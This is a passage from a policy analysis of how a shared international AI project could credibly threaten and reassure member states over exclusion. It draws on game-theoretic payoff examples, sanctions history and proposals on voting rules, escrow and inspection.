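The threat is the same in every row, but a member that puts its risk at 0.1 has a good reason to keep the rules, while one that puts it at 0.7 would rather attack.

A harsher threat narrows the safe range. If exclusion left the member with 70 instead of 85, it would prefer to attack at any risk above 0.375. The harsher penalty would deter rule-breaking more strongly, but the project would have to do much more to convince members that it wouldn't exclude them if they complied.

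For most countries, an attack would be worth far less than 95. New Zealand could not expect to gain anything by attacking the United States, so it would either put up with a high risk of exclusion or leave. Kydd and McManus reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. In their model, threats are useful in many disputes, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. In an AI project, assurances would probably be necessary only for the few members strong enough to think that an attack might work. China would be the obvious one if it joined.

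### Why strong states struggle to reassure

A state powerful enough to make a frightening threat is often the hardest to believe when it promises restraint. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this idea in a survey of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had made further demands on Vietnam after the deal.

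The table shows how much each change moved the average answer, on a five-point scale for belief and a four-point scale for resistance.

| | Belief that China would carry out its threat | Belief that China would stop if the US gave in | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

China's power made its threat more believable and its promise less so. In this case the effect on the threat was larger, so people were more willing to give in to a strong China. A record of keeping agreements made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and made people about 13% less willing to resist.

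The respondents were members of the public answering questions about a made-up dispute, and governments with more at stake may reason differently. A new AI project would have no record, so members would have to judge it by what its leading state had done elsewhere. They might look at how often the United States has changed its chip export rules.

Whatever a state does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise to spare a target that complies less believable. Pauly (2025) calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. He studied threats against countries with nuclear weapons programmes and found three common reasons why they feared punishment even if they complied.

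A threat of exclusion can fail to deter when the same punishment enforces several demands, because meeting one of them may not avert it. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders saw no point in giving up their nuclear weapons to escape sanctions, because the sanctions were also aimed at apartheid. Forethought's draft could create the same problem, since a state can lose its good standing for "aggressive action" as well as for training a forbidden model. A member might keep every rule about AI and still lose access over a dispute about fishing grounds or Taiwan.

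Someone else may also punish the state after it has satisfied the government making the demand. In 2015, for example, Iran had to consider whether Israel or the US Congress would accept a deal that President Obama had agreed to.

A member's remaining fear is that conceding would reveal too much. If it admitted to one secret training run, the others might conclude that it had hidden more. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the United States and Britain showed it some of what they already knew, so that it could confess without telling them much that was new.

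Pauly finds that threats won some concession in 15 of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes, so an assurance does not have to be perfect. But several of those deals later broke down. American and British aircraft helped to overthrow Libya's leader eight years after he agreed to give up his nuclear programme, and North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason not to disarm.

### How quickly exclusion hurts

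The example above assumed that a member could not attack after losing access. If it could, it would still get 95 by attacking after the others excluded it, so waiting would be worth 110 − 15*x*, which is more than 95 unless exclusion is certain. The pressure to strike early therefore comes from a cutoff that would quickly take away the member's ability to fight.

It therefore matters what the member uses the AI for. A state that relied on it for medical research and office work would become poorer if it lost access, but its army could still fight the following year. A state that had built its air or cyber defences around it could be much weaker within days. Remote access can end that quickly, as it did when Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026.

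A period of notice before exclusion would give a member time to appeal, but also time to attack while it still had the shared AI. The member would probably wait if it thought it could win the appeal, but it might use the notice period to prepare for war if it believed the others had already made up their minds.

### Whether a state can get back in

An excluded state has less reason to fight if it expects to regain access. Suppose it has a chance *r* of regaining full access before it falls far behind. Exclusion is then worth 85 + 25*r*, which reaches 95 when *r* is 0.4. If *r* is higher than that, the state would not gain by attacking, even if exclusion were certain.

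The state also has to know what it must do to regain access. In 1941 the United States published no terms for releasing Japan's payments, and Pauly argues that Roosevelt made matters worse in September by adding conditions after Japan had offered concessions.

Governments find penalties easier to impose than to lift. According to Pauly, between 2009 and 2019 the US Treasury's sanctions office added about twice as many names to its lists as it removed. Even relief that a government has agreed to may not arrive. In September 2023 Iran freed five American prisoners, and in return the United States let $6 billion of Iran's oil money move to Qatar. The next month Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

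Under Forethought's draft, deciding whether a country is in good standing takes a two-thirds vote. That would protect a country from a hasty exclusion, but letting it back in would presumably take another two-thirds vote, which the United States could block on its own. Pauly suggests that sanctions should expire unless someone renews them. If exclusions worked this way, those who wanted one to continue would have to make the case for renewing it.

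### Whether a member could manage alone

When the United States proposed Intelsat, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system. They soon realised their technology was not good enough, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. By the 1980s regional systems, including a European one, were competing with Intelsat, so exclusion would have mattered much less.

A member of a shared AI project might instead become more dependent on it over time. It would have promised not to train its own frontier models, and its researchers might have gone to work for the project, so after ten years it could be further from having its own system than when it joined. In Copeland's terms, its adjustment costs would have grown.

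If the member kept enough skilled people and computing power to get by, exclusion might leave it with 98 instead of 85. It would still lose 12 units if excluded, so it would have a reason to obey the rules, but an attack worth 95 would now be worse than accepting exclusion. The safest threat of exclusion is probably one that would hurt a state considerably but leave it in a tolerable position outside.

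But the project might not tolerate a state that built its own AI. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on building AGI, so an excluded state that started training large models would be directly challenging its former partners. They might sabotage or bomb the work. A state that expected this would be much less reassured by having the skill to build its own system.

### Whether the others would gain a lasting lead

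A state excluded from a useful technology might lose income. If the remaining members acquire a decisive strategic advantage, it might lose its independence too, so 85 would be far too high a value for life outside.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that such a lead is unlikely, since superintelligence would emerge from many small steps and reach some fields long before others. New drugs would still need trials, and new weapons would still need factories. If so, an excluded state would have years to catch up or negotiate. But its response would depend on whether its leaders believed this. A project that advertised itself as the last chance to control superintelligence would imply to its members that exclusion was a disaster.

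### What an attack could achieve

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that if one country led in AI, other states might threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts needed for making chips, to get access to its models. It argues that such threats would be less likely against a project shared by a group of governments, because the group would be stronger together, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer enemies outside.

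That reasoning is about outsiders, but a member would have other options. Forethought would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States, so a member about to lose access might take over the ones on its own soil. To make a seizure less useful, the project would encrypt its models and split them between the nine founders, so the member would get the buildings and chips but could not run the models unless six founders agreed.

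The founders would also have kill switches for the data centres. Forethought intends these to stop the United States from taking over the project. But if each founder could use its switch alone, any of them could also respond to a threat of exclusion by shutting the system down. The Netherlands and Japan could stop supplying chipmaking equipment. Both responses would be damaging but much less dangerous than missiles, and a state that could respond in these ways would be less likely to need missiles. Under the proposed terms, China would have neither option because it would not join as a founder.

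### Who decides

A member's estimate of *x* depends partly on how many others can shut it out. Suppose each of nine founders could cut off a member without the others' agreement, and each had a 10% chance of doing so for its own reasons. The chance that at least one would do so is 61%, just past the break-even point in the example. If exclusion instead required six of the nine to agree, the chance would be less than 0.01%. These figures assume the founders decide independently. Allies often act together, so the second figure is much too low, but the gap between the two rules would still be large.

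Forethought's voting rules protect the founders better than anyone else. Together the founders would hold 67% of the shares, just over the two-thirds needed to declare any other state out of good standing, even if every other shareholder objected. No two-thirds vote could pass against the United States. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all the shares on offer and only countries' shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to about 68%, enough for a two-thirds majority alone. The main check would then be a rule that two-thirds of the founders must also agree. That rule appears in the proposal but not in the draft treaty's voting clause.

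Monteiro and Debs warned that an institution can restrain a powerful state but can also help it organise an exclusion, and small differences in voting rules could decide which happens. But these rules would cover only formal decisions. The order that led Anthropic to switch off its models came from a single American department. Unless the project could stop a member government from issuing a similar order for hardware on its territory, a vote in its council would offer limited protection.

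### Could the stronger members bind themselves?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a harder version of the problem: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They do not discuss exclusion from a shared project, but an excluded state would have the same worry about its former partners.

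Patell and Guest think two things make such a promise difficult. AI might make the United States so powerful that penalties that matter today would become trivial. The country's intentions might also change, because new people took office or because the same people wanted more once they could get it.

The paper discusses several signals of restraint that would need no new technology. The United States could make public promises, appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, give Congress more control over first strikes, and write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. It argues that these would probably not be enough. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to a state that had grown more powerful than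 they were. Some signals might even alarm rivals, who could take them as a sign that new weapons were on the way.

Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much either. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 by abusing its lead. After spending 20 on a gesture, it ends up with 30 if it abuses the lead and −20 if it doesn't. The difference is still 50, so the gesture hasn't changed what it wants to do. A penalty that it pays only if it breaks its promise would change this, provided the penalty is at least 50.

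An escrow is one way to create such a penalty. The United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest computer chips, which could sit in another country while Americans went on using them remotely. Forethought's data centres outside the United States would work similarly. But Patell and Guest caution that an escrow large enough to restrain a state with advanced AI might be too large for any government to accept today, and that a state with that much power might be able to take the chips back by force. The third party could destroy them first, but only if it noticed in time.

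The strongest measures would remove the option of abuse altogether. The United States could build AI that lacked dangerous abilities or refused to use them against other countries. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees and are frank about the obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- Rivals would have to check the known systems and also satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones.
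- An AI that only did ordinary research might still invent something that could be used as a weapon.
- A harmless system might help to build a successor that was not harmless. Preventing this could mean fixing an AI's goals permanently, which would be dangerous if the goals were wrong.

They also consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable American data centres or weapons after an American first strike. Either would have to detect an attack correctly even though both sides would have reasons to fool it, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

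Patell and Guest nevertheless think restraint is worth pursuing, because rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse it. A little more confidence may be enough to keep them from attacking, and they may need it only until they catch up. This is more plausible if RAND's researchers are right that the risk of preventive war is low to begin with.

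Guaranteeing access to a shared system should usually be easier than guaranteeing a rival's survival. The other members would gain fairly little by shutting out a state that followed the rules, so a moderate amount in escrow might be enough to deter them. This no longer holds if shutting that state out is a step towards dominating it.

### Rules need a penalty

The best objection to this reassurance is that a project that could not exclude anyone would have no way to enforce its rules. A member could use the shared AI while secretly training a more dangerous model of its own. Giving every member a complete copy of the AI would be the surest way to guarantee access, but nobody could take that copy back from a member that misused it. Forethought describes the loss of benefits as an enforcement mechanism, meant to make states outside the project respect at least minimal safety standards.

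Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt dangerous AI development instead of sharing it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect that someone else would catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not make others stop. Their agreement would therefore rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting a violator's AI projects.

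Now suppose a member of the example can also cheat. A member that secretly breaks the training limit gets 115 if it keeps its access and 85 if the others exclude it. The table shows its best choice and what that choice is worth.

| | 10% risk of exclusion for members that comply | 70% risk for members that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% risk for members that cheat | Comply (107.5) | Attack (95) |
| 20% risk for members that cheat | Cheat (109) | Cheat (109) |

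The bottom row supports the objection. If the project rarely punishes cheats, its members will cheat, however well it treats those that comply. But in the right-hand column, tougher enforcement leads cheats to attack. The project needs to make breaking the rules much riskier for members than keeping them.

Pauly points out that giving up the means of punishment is a poor way to reassure someone who must still be threatened. A project could instead limit the occasions on which it would exclude members. The survey by Cebul and colleagues gives this some support, since China's record of restraint made its promises more believable without making its threats less so. But if excluding a cheat took years of hearings and the consent of its closest allies, the risk for cheats would soon fall towards 20%.

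Better inspection would catch more cheats and clear more innocent countries. Scher and colleagues propose keeping any group of advanced chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Research is harder to monitor than hardware, so they would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find out whether a country was developing forbidden methods. Such evidence is easy to dispute, and a government that distrusted the project would probably dismiss it as a pretext.

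Even honest inspectors could wrongly conclude that a compliant member had cheated. If the chance of this were 5% each year and exclusion were permanent, the member would have about a 60% chance of being wrongly excluded within eighteen years. An appeals process that corrected four out of five such mistakes would cut that to about 17%, without making exclusion less likely for a member that really had cheated.
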